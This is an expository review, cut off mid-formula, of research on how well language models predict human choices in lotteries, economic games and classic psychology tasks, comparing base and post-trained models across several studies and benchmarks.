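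People may also expect others to be more rational than they are. In an earlier experiment by Alan Jern and colleagues, participants ranked 47 choices between sets of items, such as candies of different colours, by how strongly each choice suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. Their rankings closely followed a model in which the chooser is rational. Liu and colleagues gave the same task to the language models, and GPT-4o's ranking after reasoning had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking. One possible explanation is that the models have learned how people expect others to choose. But Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict the choices between gambles, so it's unclear whether people would have done better than GPT-4o.

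### What behavioural theory can do

Models that combine psychological theory with machine learning provide a fair standard for these predictions. In *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, Marantz and Plonsky treat BEAST-GB, which Ori Plonsky and colleagues developed, as the best current model for gambles described in numbers. It builds on an older theory called BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools). According to BEAST, people are sensitive to expected values but also imagine possible outcomes of each option, sometimes in biased ways. For example, they may expect the worst outcome, or focus on whether they will win or lose and neglect the amount. BEAST accounts for 14 known departures from rational choice. In BEAST-GB, a machine-learning program learns from data how to combine quantities derived from this theory.

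Marantz and Plonsky used the choices13k problems with stated probabilities and no feedback. After training on 935 of them, BEAST-GB predicted the share of people choosing each option in the other 104 with a mean squared error of about 0.009, or a typical miss of about 10 percentage points. GPT-4o, fine-tuned on the same 935 problems, had a mean squared error of 0.0104.

Liu and colleagues used problems with feedback, so the two sets of results don't overlap and the errors aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is very large. Rescaling GPT-4 Turbo's all-or-nothing predictions in the best possible way, for example by turning every "100%" into "64%", would still leave an error of $s^2(1-r^2)$, or about 0.03, which is three times that of BEAST-GB. So the old untuned models' predictions contained some information about which gambles people prefer, but much less than a theory-based model can extract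 from under a thousand examples.

### Lotteries described in words

Outside the laboratory, people seldom see exact probabilities. Marantz and Plonsky studied this situation with TextualChoices-1K, a set of 1,000 choices between two lotteries described without numbers. Payoffs and probabilities were drawn at random, and a language model then turned each lottery into a sentence or so of ordinary prose. About 31 people answered each problem. Each person made five one-off choices, one per problem, without feedback, and received a bonus that depended on the outcomes.

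Describing gambles in words instead of numbers can reverse which option looks sensible. One problem pairs a certain payoff of 1 with a lottery that pays 5 with probability 0.23 and 2 otherwise. A reader who sees these numbers can tell that the lottery always pays more. The verbal version described the first option as consistent but without surprisingly high rewards, and the second as suited to risk-takers who enjoy the prospect of a larger gain. A cautious reader of that version could reasonably choose the first.

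Marantz and Plonsky used 900 problems for training and tuning and tested each method on the remaining 100. The main methods were:

| Method | Mean squared error | Majority choice predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on word problems and number problems | 0.0110 | 88% |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on word problems only | 0.0121 | 87% |
| Text embeddings with a small neural network | 0.0138 | 89% |
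| Untuned language model choosing as a participant, then regression | 0.0170 | 87% |
| The same, with personalities based on BEAST | 0.0220 | 81% |
| BEAST features extracted from the text by a language model | 0.0395 | 73% |

A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage. For each problem, Marantz and Plonsky subtracted one option's embedding from the other's and trained a separate program to predict people's choices from the difference. The untuned language model chose between the lotteries itself, without such training. Its predictions still relied on human data, because a regression fitted to human choices converted its answers into predicted shares of people choosing each lottery.

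With that help, the untuned model predicted the majority's choice as often as GPT-4o fine-tuned on the same kind of problem, but it was worse at predicting the size of the majority. How much worse depends on how much of the error comes from noise in the samples of 31 people. If half of all people prefer an option, the share in such a sample will typically be off by nine percentage points, which adds about 0.008 to the squared error. If 80% prefer it, noise adds about 0.005. If noise contributes 0.006 on average, the best fine-tuned model has an avoidable error of 0.005 and the untuned one 0.011. With only 100 test problems, the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

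Theory helped most with numerical gambles and least here. Training GPT-4o on 20,000 artificial choices generated by BEAST didn't improve its predictions, and predictions based on BEAST's features, extracted from the text, were the least accurate. Marantz and Plonsky suggest that concepts designed for exact payoffs may lose their value in ambiguous prose. They tried only one theory, and their way of extracting its features may have missed important parts of it.

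An untuned model's tendency to follow expected value may also matter less when there are no numbers to calculate with. That could explain why the model did fairly well, though this study did not test the same untuned model on both versions of the same lotteries.

### Asking the model to choose for itself

Newer models differ sharply in how they choose. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 language models and 360 Americans the same three pairs of gambles. They varied the order of the options, whether the outcomes were gains or losses, and whether the model had to explain its choice. Each model answered every version ten times.

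The leading commercial and open models fell into two groups. Models trained to reason at length before answering (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) made choices that had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the expected-value rule. For conversational models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlations were below 0.5. Neither group's choices were very similar to people's. The highest correlation with human choices was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5, and the reasoning models' choices were less like people's than the conversational models' were.

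Those low figures partly reflect the choice of gambles. Ge and colleagues picked pairs on which people depart strongly from expected value, and human choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with the choices that maximise it. A model that maximises expected value will inevitably match people poorly on such gambles. Three pairs are also too few to estimate how often such a model would differ from people on gambles in general.

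The conversational models also differed from people in that their choices depended heavily on which option came first and on whether the problem described gains or losses. People's choices, like those of the reasoning models, depended much less on either. A conversational model can therefore depart from rational choice more than people do without being a better model of human choice.

In some prompts, Ge and colleagues also listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option instead of stating the probabilities. Psychologists have long known that people choose differently when they learn about risks from experience, and the "DH gap" in the paper's title is the corresponding difference between choices based on descriptions and choices based on histories. With histories, the choices of all the leading models moved closer to people's and further from the expected-value rule. The shift was large for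 conversational models and mostly modest for reasoning models. Part of the closer match came from a change in people's choices, which moved closer to expected value when they saw histories.

Asking for a one-sentence reason moved most models closer to the expected-value rule, but asking for mathematical reasoning often left them further from it than the short explanation did. Ge and colleagues didn't collect every type of explanation from their human participants, so we don't know whether people would have shifted the same way.

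Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, also had models choose for themselves, but they separated preferences from beliefs. They gave twelve models released between 2022 and 2024 six questions about preferences, such as whether to accept a risk, and ten about beliefs, such as whether a run of heads makes tails more likely on the next toss. Most of the questions were classics from psychology, and each model answered each one 100 times. Bini and colleagues called an answer "human-like" if it was irrational and matched the most common human response.

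One preference question from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky has two scenarios. In the first, you have been given \$1,000 and must choose between a certain \$500 more and an even chance of \$1,000 more. In the second, you have been given \$2,000 and must choose between a certain loss of \$500 and an even chance of losing \$1,000. The possible final amounts are the same in both, but most people take the certain option in the first and gamble in the second.

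For the largest and newest models in the study, answers to preference questions were often human-like, and answers to belief questions were mostly rational:

| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Among the twelve models, newer ones gave more human-like answers about preferences and more rational answers about beliefs. Larger models showed the same pattern, although the increase in human-like preferences with size wasn't statistically significant.

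This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that more capable models follow expected value more closely, but the two studies define "rational" differently. In each scenario of the Kahneman and Tversky question, all the options have the same expected value, so expected value gives no reason to prefer one. Bini and colleagues count an answer as rational if the model avoids the gamble in both scenarios. They also asked for the choice before the explanation, so the models didn't reason in writing before choosing. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the models followed expected value closely only when they reasoned first.

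Giving the majority's answers is also a weak match to human choices, because real participants disagree with each other. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave the majority's pair of answers to the Kahneman and Tversky question in all 100 runs, and Llama 3 70B never did.

Short instructions changed the answers slightly. Telling the models to act as rational investors raised the share of rational answers to preference questions by 4.3 percentage points, and telling them to act as ordinary retail investors lowered it by 3.9. Bini and colleagues also tried a longer prompt that summarized prospect theory and told the models to avoid the mistakes it describes. This had the opposite of the intended effect on three questions related to the theory, where rational answers fell by about 29 points and human-like answers rose by about 20.

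### Standing in for a particular person

In a third approach, researchers give the model some facts about a participant and ask it to answer in that person's place. The model still makes the choice itself, but the researchers score that choice as a prediction of the participant's.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, compared the lottery choices of GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, with those that 1,307 people in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing had made in earlier surveys. The prompt gave each person's age, gender, education, income and city. Both models chose more cautiously than the participants, which is a different error from following expected value too closely. The instruction to "carefully consider and compare the expected income with the potential risks" may have encouraged this caution.

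o1-mini came closer to the human choices than GPT-4o, so reasoning models aren't always the worse match. For Hong Kong and Nanjing, Song and colleagues also tried prompts in Chinese, the language closer to the participants' everyday speech. Both models then did worse than with English prompts.

Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, gave the models more information. First, 1,648 people talked to a chatbot about a topic such as music or banking and then faced one of six decision problems. Three tested framing, in which wording the same facts differently can change a choice. The other three tested status quo bias, a preference for whatever is already in place. In one of these, participants chose between two academic jobs, and some read that they already held one of them. The models received each participant's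 demographic details and the conversation up to the decision, and then had to respond as that participant.

GPT-4.1's accuracy ranged from 48% to 76% across the six problems, where a coin flip would get 50%. Adding the conversation to the demographic details seemed to help a great deal in two of them. Accuracy rose from 47% to 63% in a choice between driving and public transport, and from 62% to 76% in an investment problem.

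But the model wasn't learning much about the individuals. When Pilli and Nallur replaced the participants' replies with random text, accuracy barely changed. The model's best result in any single condition, 86%, came from the transport problem, where 38 of 44 participants chose the car and GPT-4.1 chose the car for all 44. Guessing the majority's choice every time would have done equally well. The conversation had changed the one answer the model gave for everybody.

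At the group level, Pilli and Nallur checked whether each model showed a bias where people did and none where they didn't. They used the six problems, each after a simple or a demanding conversation, which made twelve cases. People showed a statistically significant bias in six of them. With a minimal instruction to act as a participant, GPT-4.1 matched people in nine cases and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini in ten. A model that always showed a bias would have matched people in six.

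Even when GPT-4.1 showed a bias in the same direction as people, the bias was usually larger. Pilli and Nallur measured each bias with Cohen's $h$, which compares two proportions. It is 0 when they are equal and about 3.14 when one is 0% and the other 100%. For the job problem after a simple conversation, $h$ was 0.46 for people and 2.78 for GPT-4.1. Nearly all the participants GPT-4.1 simulated kept whichever job the prompt said they had.

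Pilli and Nallur report that the newer GPT-5 did worse than the GPT-4 models. It predicted individuals less accurately, and at the group level it matched people in only four of the twelve cases. This ranking also depends on the prompt. When the models were instructed to be highly susceptible to cognitive biases, GPT-5 rose to eight matches and GPT-4.1 fell to seven, because GPT-4.1 now showed biases that the participants didn't have.

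## Why do models trained as assistants predict people differently?

Nearly all the models in those studies of one-off choices were post-trained, so we can't tell from the results what the assistant training contributed. Researchers can isolate its effect by comparing a base model with the post-trained model that the same developer made from it. The two have the same size and started from the same weights, so any difference comes from the later training. Two large comparisons appeared in 2026. In one, base models predicted people better in every domain of psychology it covered. In the other, they predicted people much better in repeated games but worse in one-shot games and lotteries.

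### Small losses almost everywhere

In May 2026, Binz and colleagues released Psych-201, which includes Psych-101 and has about three and a half times as many participants. It holds 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 people. Researchers from many institutions contributed experiments after a public call. The additions include moral dilemmas, economic games, studies of children, and language tasks such as deciding whether "bunkpunk" is an English word. Many records also give the participant's age, nationality or questionnaire answers, but giving the models this information barely improved their predictions of individuals.

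Binz and colleagues scored base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families on held-out participants, along with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions, to reason step by step or to process images. For each experiment they expressed the difference as Cohen's $d$, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of the scores:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean NLL of post-trained model} - \text{mean NLL of base model}}{\text{standard deviation of the NLL scores}}$$

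A positive $d$ means post-training made the predictions worse. Across experiments, $d$ averaged 0.11 for instruction tuning, 0.14 for reasoning and 0.07 for vision. The base model did better in almost every pair.

These are small effects. By the usual convention even 0.2 counts as small. In the Centaur study, the scores for single responses had a standard deviation of about 0.7, and with that spread a $d$ of 0.11 would be a gap of roughly 0.08 per response. That is hardly noticeable on one choice, though over a hundred choices the base model would give the participant's whole sequence thousands of times the probability. (The raw scores on Psych-201 can't be compared with those on Psych-101. The best model, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, scored 1.557, partly because answers typed as whole words raise the average.)

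The loss from post-training has grown over successive generations of Qwen. For instruction-tuned models, the average $d$ was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models got better at predicting people over the same period, so a new assistant may predict people no worse than an old one did, even though it falls further short of its base model. The trend comes from a single developer's models.

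Assistant training reduced prediction accuracy most on reasoning and language tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well on language tasks because they are models of human language, and that people reason with shortcuts, which training for correct answers overwrites in the model. They didn't test either idea directly. Some of the language tasks also ask for free word associations, where thousands of answers are possible. A model that has learned to put most of its probability on a few good answers will predict many participants' responses badly on these tasks, however much it knows about language.

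Prompt format doesn't seem to explain the losses. Assistants normally receive text in a chat template, with markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Binz and colleagues left the template out for their main results because every model, including those designed to use one, did better without it. With the template, the instruction-tuned models fell further behind, most of all in the Qwen3 family.

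### Repeated games and one-shot games

The other comparison, from March 2026, covers 120 pairs of open-weight models and 10,050 human decisions in games played over several rounds. There were four kinds of game:

- In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, which may lose value with every round of delay.
- In persuasion, a seller describes a product of uncertain quality and a buyer decides whether to buy.
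- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price, each with a private idea of what the product is worth.
- In repeated matrix games, two players choose between two actions at the same time, for ten rounds. One of these was the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray.

In the first three games the human participants were playing against language models, though nobody told them so.

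Each prompt gave the history of the game and ended partway through a structured answer, so that the next word had to be the decision. The researchers took the model's probabilities for the permitted answers, such as "accept" and "reject", and rescaled them to sum to one. They then correlated the probability of accepting with what people did, and counted the model with the higher correlation in each pair as the better predictor.

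For each kind of game, they also dropped a pair of models if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the permitted answers, or if neither model's correlation reached 0.3. The table lists the base model's wins first.

| Game | With both filters | Without filters | First round only | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75–4 | 100–20 | 32–61 | 82–4 |
| Persuasion | 32–4 | 87–33 | 23–30 | 31–8 |
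| Negotiation | 25–1 | 94–26 | 33–39 | 56–1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81–13 | 99–21 | not compared | not compared |
| All | 213–22 | 380–100 | | |

The main result of 213 to 22, nearly ten to one, comes from fewer than half of the possible comparisons. Without the filters, the ratio is just under four to one, which is still a large majority. But the pairs aren't independent, because thirty-two of them involve versions of Qwen and some base models share the same post-trained partner.

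A count of wins also leaves out the size of each lead, and in bargaining some leads were huge. For Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation with people's decisions was 0.39 before post-training and −0.27 afterwards, so the post-trained model tended to give a higher probability of acceptance to offers that people rejected.

The base models kept their lead when the researchers changed the wording, such as by asking the model to predict what a participant had decided, describing the player as selfish or fair-minded, or reversing the order of the answers. But when they replaced the structured ending with a plain "Answer:", base models put less than 10% of their probability on the permitted answers, and too few pairs passed the filters for a comparison. A casual prompt may therefore get nothing useful from a base model.

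In the first round, before there was any history to use, post-trained models won more often. The bargaining result is clearly more than chance, but the other two could easily be chance.

Post-trained models also did better in two tests without repeated play, though both counts are less convincing than they look. They won 57 to 14 on 2,416 one-shot matrix games and 62 to 28 on Marantz and Plonsky's collection of lotteries described in words.

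In the one-shot games, the published correlations between individual models and people's choices all lie between −0.13 and 0.16, for both base and post-trained models. On that evidence, neither kind predicted people's choices, and no pair would have passed the 0.3 filter. These low correlations are strange, because the same researchers report that the game-theoretic solution had a correlation of 0.62 with people's choices and 0.41 with post-trained models' choices. If people's and post-trained models' choices had only that solution in common, the correlation between them should be around 0.25.

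In the lotteries the correlations are much higher, often above 0.7, but whether the base or the post-trained model predicts better depends on the model family. Post-training raised the correlation of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.19 to 0.67. But among the 16 Qwen pairs with at least 7 billion parameters, the base model had the higher correlation in 12, including all five with at least 32 billion, and tied in two. Perhaps some base models failed to infer the task from the prompt, and instruction tuning fixed that. Where the base model could already do the task, post-training usually made its predictions slightly worse.

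### More certain, or wrong about the favourite?

Overconfidence is an obvious possible explanation, because it worsens the NLL even when a model correctly predicts which option people choose most often. Post-training might only exaggerate preferences that the base model had already estimated well.

Binz and colleagues checked whether overconfidence explains the difference by counting how often each model's most probable answer was the one the participant gave. Overconfidence exaggerates a model's preferences without changing which answer comes first, so it should leave this accuracy unchanged. But on the tasks with a fixed set of options, post-trained models were also less accurate than their base models, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation. It could still account for much of the worsening in NLL. To find out how much, researchers could rescale each model's probabilities with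 a single fitted number, which makes all its predictions more or less extreme without reordering them, and compare the scores again.

*HumanDec* (2026) compares two pairs of models on predicting how people categorise images. Each pair consists of a base model and a version post-trained to make decisions. After calibration, which corrects over- or underconfidence, the post-trained models predicted people's choices better than the base models did.

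There is other evidence that post-training distorts probabilities. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tests whether a model's answers follow a distribution it has been asked to produce, using total variation distance, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. For OLMo-2, whose developers released a version from each stage of training, the distance was 0.236 for the base model. It rose to 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after training on which of two answers is preferred, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Extra training on computer code, without instructions, did not have this effect.

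A standard result about reinforcement learning shows how one process can both exaggerate preferences and change the favourite. Developers often train a model to earn a high reward $r$ while penalising it for moving away from the base model. If the training works perfectly, the new probability of an answer $x$ is

$$p_{\text{new}}(x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(x)\, e^{\,r(x)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose 60% of people reject a certain offer, and the base model gives rejection a probability of exactly 0.6. If the reward for accepting is higher by $2\beta$, the odds of accepting are multiplied by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The new model accepts with a probability of 0.83, so it now favours the minority's choice, and its expected NLL rises from 0.67 to 1.14.

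If the reward favours rejecting by the same amount, the new model rejects with a probability of 0.92. It correctly favours the option that most people choose, but the NLL still rises to 1.05 because people are divided. If 95% of people reject the offer and the base model still rejects with a probability of 0.6, the same push towards rejecting lowers the NLL from 0.53 to 0.21. Post-training of this kind should therefore improve predictions when people largely agree on the answer that the training rewards, and worsen them when people disagree or prefer another answer.

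*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in survey-like questions: instruction tuning helped models predict people's answers when people mostly agreed, and hurt when they were divided. It asked 45 models to predict how groups of people had answered questions from 20 datasets, mostly about opinions, personality and judgement. For 13 base models and their instruction-tuned versions, it compared the benefit of tuning with the normalised entropy of the human answers, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the answers split evenly. The benefit was large at low entropy and fell almost in a straight line as entropy rose (a correlation of −0.94), reaching zero at about 0.8 and becoming a loss above that. With two options, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76% to 24%.

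Hu and colleagues then separated the effect of tuning on the overall score into two parts. The score runs from 0 for assuming that every option is equally popular to 100 for a perfect match. In their statistical model, tuning lowered the score 1.7 points by making predictions less spread out and raised it 6.5 points in other ways, probably because tuned models follow instructions better.

### Do they predict what people should do?

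The researchers who compared the 120 pairs attribute their results to a normative bias. They think post-training moves a model's predictions towards what people ought to do or would approve of. This improves predictions in one-shot games, where people stay fairly close to the textbook solution, and worsens them in long games, where people retaliate, bluff and return favours.

Their direct evidence comes from the one-shot games. They calculated each game's Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The post-trained models' choices had an average correlation of 0.41 with the equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for the base models. The shift is moderate, and they measured closeness to a norm only in these games.

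The explanation is harder to apply to the lotteries because their descriptions contain no numbers, so there is no expected value to calculate and no agreed right answer. Understanding the instructions better would explain the post-trained models' success there at least as well.

The word "normative" can also mean either what is rational or what people approve of. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is to betray the other player, while most people who grade an assistant's answers would presumably approve of cooperating. If either choice counts as normative, the explanation can fit almost any result. A sharper test would have people rate which choice is admirable and which is smart, then check which one post-training moves the model towards.

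Studies of cognitive biases give the idea mixed support. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites earlier work in which intuitive errors made by older GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT, which fits a shift towards correct answers. It also cites work in which instruction tuning introduced biases that the base model lacked. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) reports bias scores for two older models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. A score of 0 means no bias, and a negative score means a bias opposite to the human one. The certainty effect is an excessive preference for sure outcomes. Belief bias, which was tested with valid and invalid arguments, is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

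| Bias | OLMo, base | OLMo, fine-tuned | T5, base | T5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

All six scores moved away from zero after instruction tuning, four in the human direction and two in the opposite one. If tuning simply made models more rational, the scores should have moved towards zero. A base model's near-zero score may not reflect rationality, because a model that answers more or less at random also shows no bias.

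Itzhak and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on the other's instruction data and measured 32 biases. Models with the same base had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data. Post-training seems to change tendencies that a model already has, and the direction of the change depends on both the model and the training.

Another, simpler explanation for the base models' success in later rounds is that they are trained to continue whatever document they are given. If the transcript shows a player who retaliates, the most likely continuation is more retaliation. An assistant is trained to give a good answer, and it may make less use of the player's habits. Its predictions would then get worse as the history grows, even if it weren't biased towards textbook behaviour. Researchers could separate the two explanations by replacing the player's earlier decisions with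 someone else's. If the base model's lead comes from following the individual, most of it should disappear.

### Do the two comparisons conflict?

The two comparisons share some human data, but one reports that post-training makes models worse at predicting people in every domain, while the other reports the opposite in one-shot games. These results conflict less than they seem to because the two comparisons used different tasks for the models.

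Each Psych-201 prompt contains the participant's session so far, so even in a set of one-shot games, the model predicts a person's next choice with their earlier choices in the prompt. In the 120-pair comparison, the model was given each one-shot game alone, and the researchers compared its probability for each choice with the share of people who made it. Nearly every prediction in Psych-201 therefore resembles those in the later rounds of the repeated games, where base models also did better. Scoring only the first response of each Psych-201 session would test whether this history explains the base models' lead. If it does, the lead should shrink or reverse.

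The measures differ too. NLL penalises a model for being too confident and for favouring the wrong option, while correlation ignores some of these errors. If a model's probability of acceptance is too high by 0.2 for every offer, its correlation with people's decisions doesn't change, but its NLL may get much worse. Correlation is therefore more lenient towards post-trained models, which makes it more striking that they did so much worse than base models at predicting people's choices in repeated games.

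Binz and colleagues averaged $d$ over the experiments in a domain, so an overall loss could hide a few experiments in which post-training helped. The win counts show such reversals but not their size.

Both comparisons may underrate post-trained models because they read probabilities directly from the network. Hu and colleagues also asked instruction-tuned models to state the percentage of people who would choose each option. For every such model they tested, the stated percentages were much closer to the human answers than the probabilities were. Many of the models' probabilities matched the human answers less well than an even split would have. An assistant may be able to predict how people divide without dividing its own answers that way. The *SimBench* comparison also calls for caution, because its base models were not asked to state percentages.

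No one outside the companies can run these comparisons on the leading commercial models, because their developers don't release the base versions.

### Further training on human choices

Post-training doesn't have to make predictions worse. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on the tasks in Psych-201 that weren't part of its training data. It predicted people better than its base model did, by an average $d$ of 0.28 (standard error 0.10), so the true benefit is plausibly between about 0.1 and 0.5. The estimate is twice the average loss from reasoning training.

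The size of the benefit depends on the test. On *SimBench*, which has few tasks like those in Psych-101, the base Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.2 out of 100, Centaur 8.5 and the ordinary instruction-tuned version 16.6. The instruction-tuned model stated percentages, while the other two were scored from their output probabilities, so its lead over Centaur may come partly from this difference in method. Centaur's lead over the base model can't, because both were scored the same way.

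How closely a model matches people depends on what it is trained to produce. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports the same for written replies. Training on human preferences didn't by itself make a model's replies more like people's, and sometimes made them less so. Training on replies people had written made its replies harder to tell from human ones and brought their length and variety closer to the human range.

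Training on correct answers can still help models predict people's choices, even on a task designed to produce mistakes. *HumanDec* uses photographs distorted with noise so that people sometimes misidentify them. Models trained on the correct labels generally predicted human responses better overall, as measured by negative log-likelihood (NLL), than models trained on people's own choices. But when people misidentified an image, the models trained on human choices more often predicted which wrong answer people gave.

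## Do the models err, learn and differ from one another as people do?

A negative log-likelihood (NLL) combines every kind of mistake into one number, so two models with the same score can make quite different mistakes, and only one of them may err as people do. To tell them apart, researchers sort the answers by condition and count each kind of error, let the models learn over many rounds, and check how much simulated participants differ from one another.

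### The mistakes behind a shared effect

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave text versions of 13 classic psychology tasks to 54 open-weight models with 0.36 to 141 billion parameters. For each task, they compared the models' answers with data from an earlier human study.

In one of these tasks, the n-back, letters appear one at a time and the participant says whether the current letter matches the one two places earlier. After G, V, g, the right answer is "match", because case doesn't count. Some non-matching letters are lures, which typically appeared one or three places earlier. Both people and the models wrongly answer "match" more often to lures than to other non-matching letters.

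But the models also answered "match" to 33% of the ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people. They answered "match" only 5 percentage points more often to real matches than to lures, compared with 37 points for people. Forgetting can't explain these errors, because the earlier letters stay in the prompt.

Some of the models barely did the task. Sixteen gave nearly the same answer every time, although excluding them only reduces the excess of false alarms from 26 points to 24. Another 32 passed the minimal test of answering "match" reliably more often when it was right than when it was wrong, but 19 of them had a balanced accuracy below 60%, where guessing gives 50%. A lure effect in a model that can barely do the task is weak evidence that it makes the error for the same reason people do.

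The models showed a similar exaggeration in the Stroop task. They named the colour correctly 93% of the time when it agreed with the word and 56% of the time when it conflicted, while people's accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%. On conflicting items, the models answered with the distracting word 38% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

The average over models can also match the human result when no single model does. In the go/no-go task, participants press a key for one colour and hold back for another. On average, the models wrongly pressed on 25% of the hold-back trials, close to the human 21%. But the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters made no such errors, so the other 45 must have averaged about 30%.

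Hou and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were in their answers to two-choice questions in French. The models were right 66% of the time and reported an average confidence of 86%, while people were right 72% of the time and reported 79%. The study measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones using type-2 AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 means that confidence separates them no better than chance. People scored 0.71 and the models 0.57.

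The models' output probabilities were more informative than the confidence they stated. For the 41 models whose most probable outputs included both possible answers often enough to compare, the probabilities scored 0.76, slightly better than people. So whether a model's confidence resembles a person's depends on whether researchers ask the model for it or take it from the output probabilities.

In a betting task, models decided whether strings of letters followed a hidden grammar and then bet one or two sweets on each answer. Thirty-seven of the 54 models always placed the same bet. One of them, Google's Gemma 3 27B, classified 87% of the strings correctly but bet low every time. The researchers also labelled the bets A and B and swapped which letter stood for which amount. Across both versions, 30 of 51 models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time. The constant bets therefore mostly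 reflect a preference for a label and are weak evidence of how confident the models were.

Larger models did better on the tasks overall but didn't consistently behave more like people. For the nine largest, the gaps from people in Stroop errors and confidence were small, though with wide uncertainty. Their n-back false alarm rate was 35 points higher than people's. In the go/no-go task, the largest models were too accurate to resemble people.

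No people took the text versions, so the rewording may explain part of these gaps. Only the three models that reasoned before answering separated matches from lures better than people do. Leading commercial models might therefore do well on the n-back, but a model that makes almost no mistakes can't replace human participants in a study of the mistakes people make.

### Faster learning, different habits

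Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, studied learning over many rounds. They recruited 360 people at two universities in China, 120 for each of three tasks, and ran five post-trained models 120 times on each task. The models were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Newer models have since replaced all five.

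In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw from four decks of cards for 80 rounds. Two decks give large rewards but even larger penalties, so they produce a net loss over time. The other two give smaller rewards but produce a net gain. In the last ten rounds, people drew from the two decks with a net gain 62% of the time, GPT-4o 71%, and the other four models more than 95%.

The two good decks have the same long-run payoff, but one has rare penalties and the other has frequent, smaller ones. On average, people drew from them about equally often. Both models outperformed people, but each favored one of the two decks. Claude took 88% of its last cards from the deck with rare penalties, and o4-mini took 80% from the deck with frequent ones.

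To compare how players learned, Li and colleagues fitted a cognitive model in which the value $E_j$ of deck $j$ changes after each round:

$$E_j(t) = A\,E_j(t-1) + \delta_j(t)\,u(t)$$

Here $u(t)$ is the subjective value of the latest outcome, and $\delta_j(t)$ is 1 for the deck the player chose and 0 for the others. The study describes $A$ as a learning rate, but in this formula it works as a memory. An outcome from ten rounds ago counts $A^{10}$ times as much as a new one. With the average estimate for people, 0.71, only 3% of its influence is left. With GPT-4o's 0.86 the figure is 21%, and with Gemini's 0.99 it is 88%. (Li and colleagues write that people weighted old and recent outcomes more evenly than the models did, but the formula implies the reverse.)

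That difference may come from the set-up. In every round the prompt listed all earlier choices and their outcomes, while people had to remember them. A fairer test would give people the same list. If people then learned as fast as the models, the difference would be due to memory rather than to how people learn.

A written record explains the second task less well, because each round is independent of the others. In the Cambridge Gambling Task, ten boxes are red or blue and one hides a coin. The player guesses that box's colour and bets between 5% and 95% of their points. People bet cautiously when the boxes were split six to four and much more when the split was nine to one. The models' bets depended far less on the odds. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini bet around 90% at every split, which is close to the strategy with the highest expected score, while GPT-4o generally stayed below 50%.

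Li and colleagues point out that people with addiction or depression also often adjust weakly to risk. If a clinical researcher used these models to simulate healthy volunteers, the control group would therefore resemble the patients in this respect.

The third task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where players sort cards by colour, shape or number without being told which, and the rule changes without warning. Four models sorted more cards correctly than people, and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as people. People made more stray errors than perseverative ones, which come from sticking to the old rule after it has changed. Every model except DeepSeek-R1 made more perseverative errors than stray ones.

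Researchers who used such models to plan an experiment would probably overestimate how fast people learn, and might stop the task before most participants had found the better options.

### When the model plays alone

The models in that study made every choice themselves, so it was an open-loop simulation. In trial-level prediction, the participant's own record does a lot of the work. Consider a program that knows nothing about slot machines and predicts the next press from the share of earlier presses:

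$$p(F) = \frac{n_F + 1}{n + 2}$$

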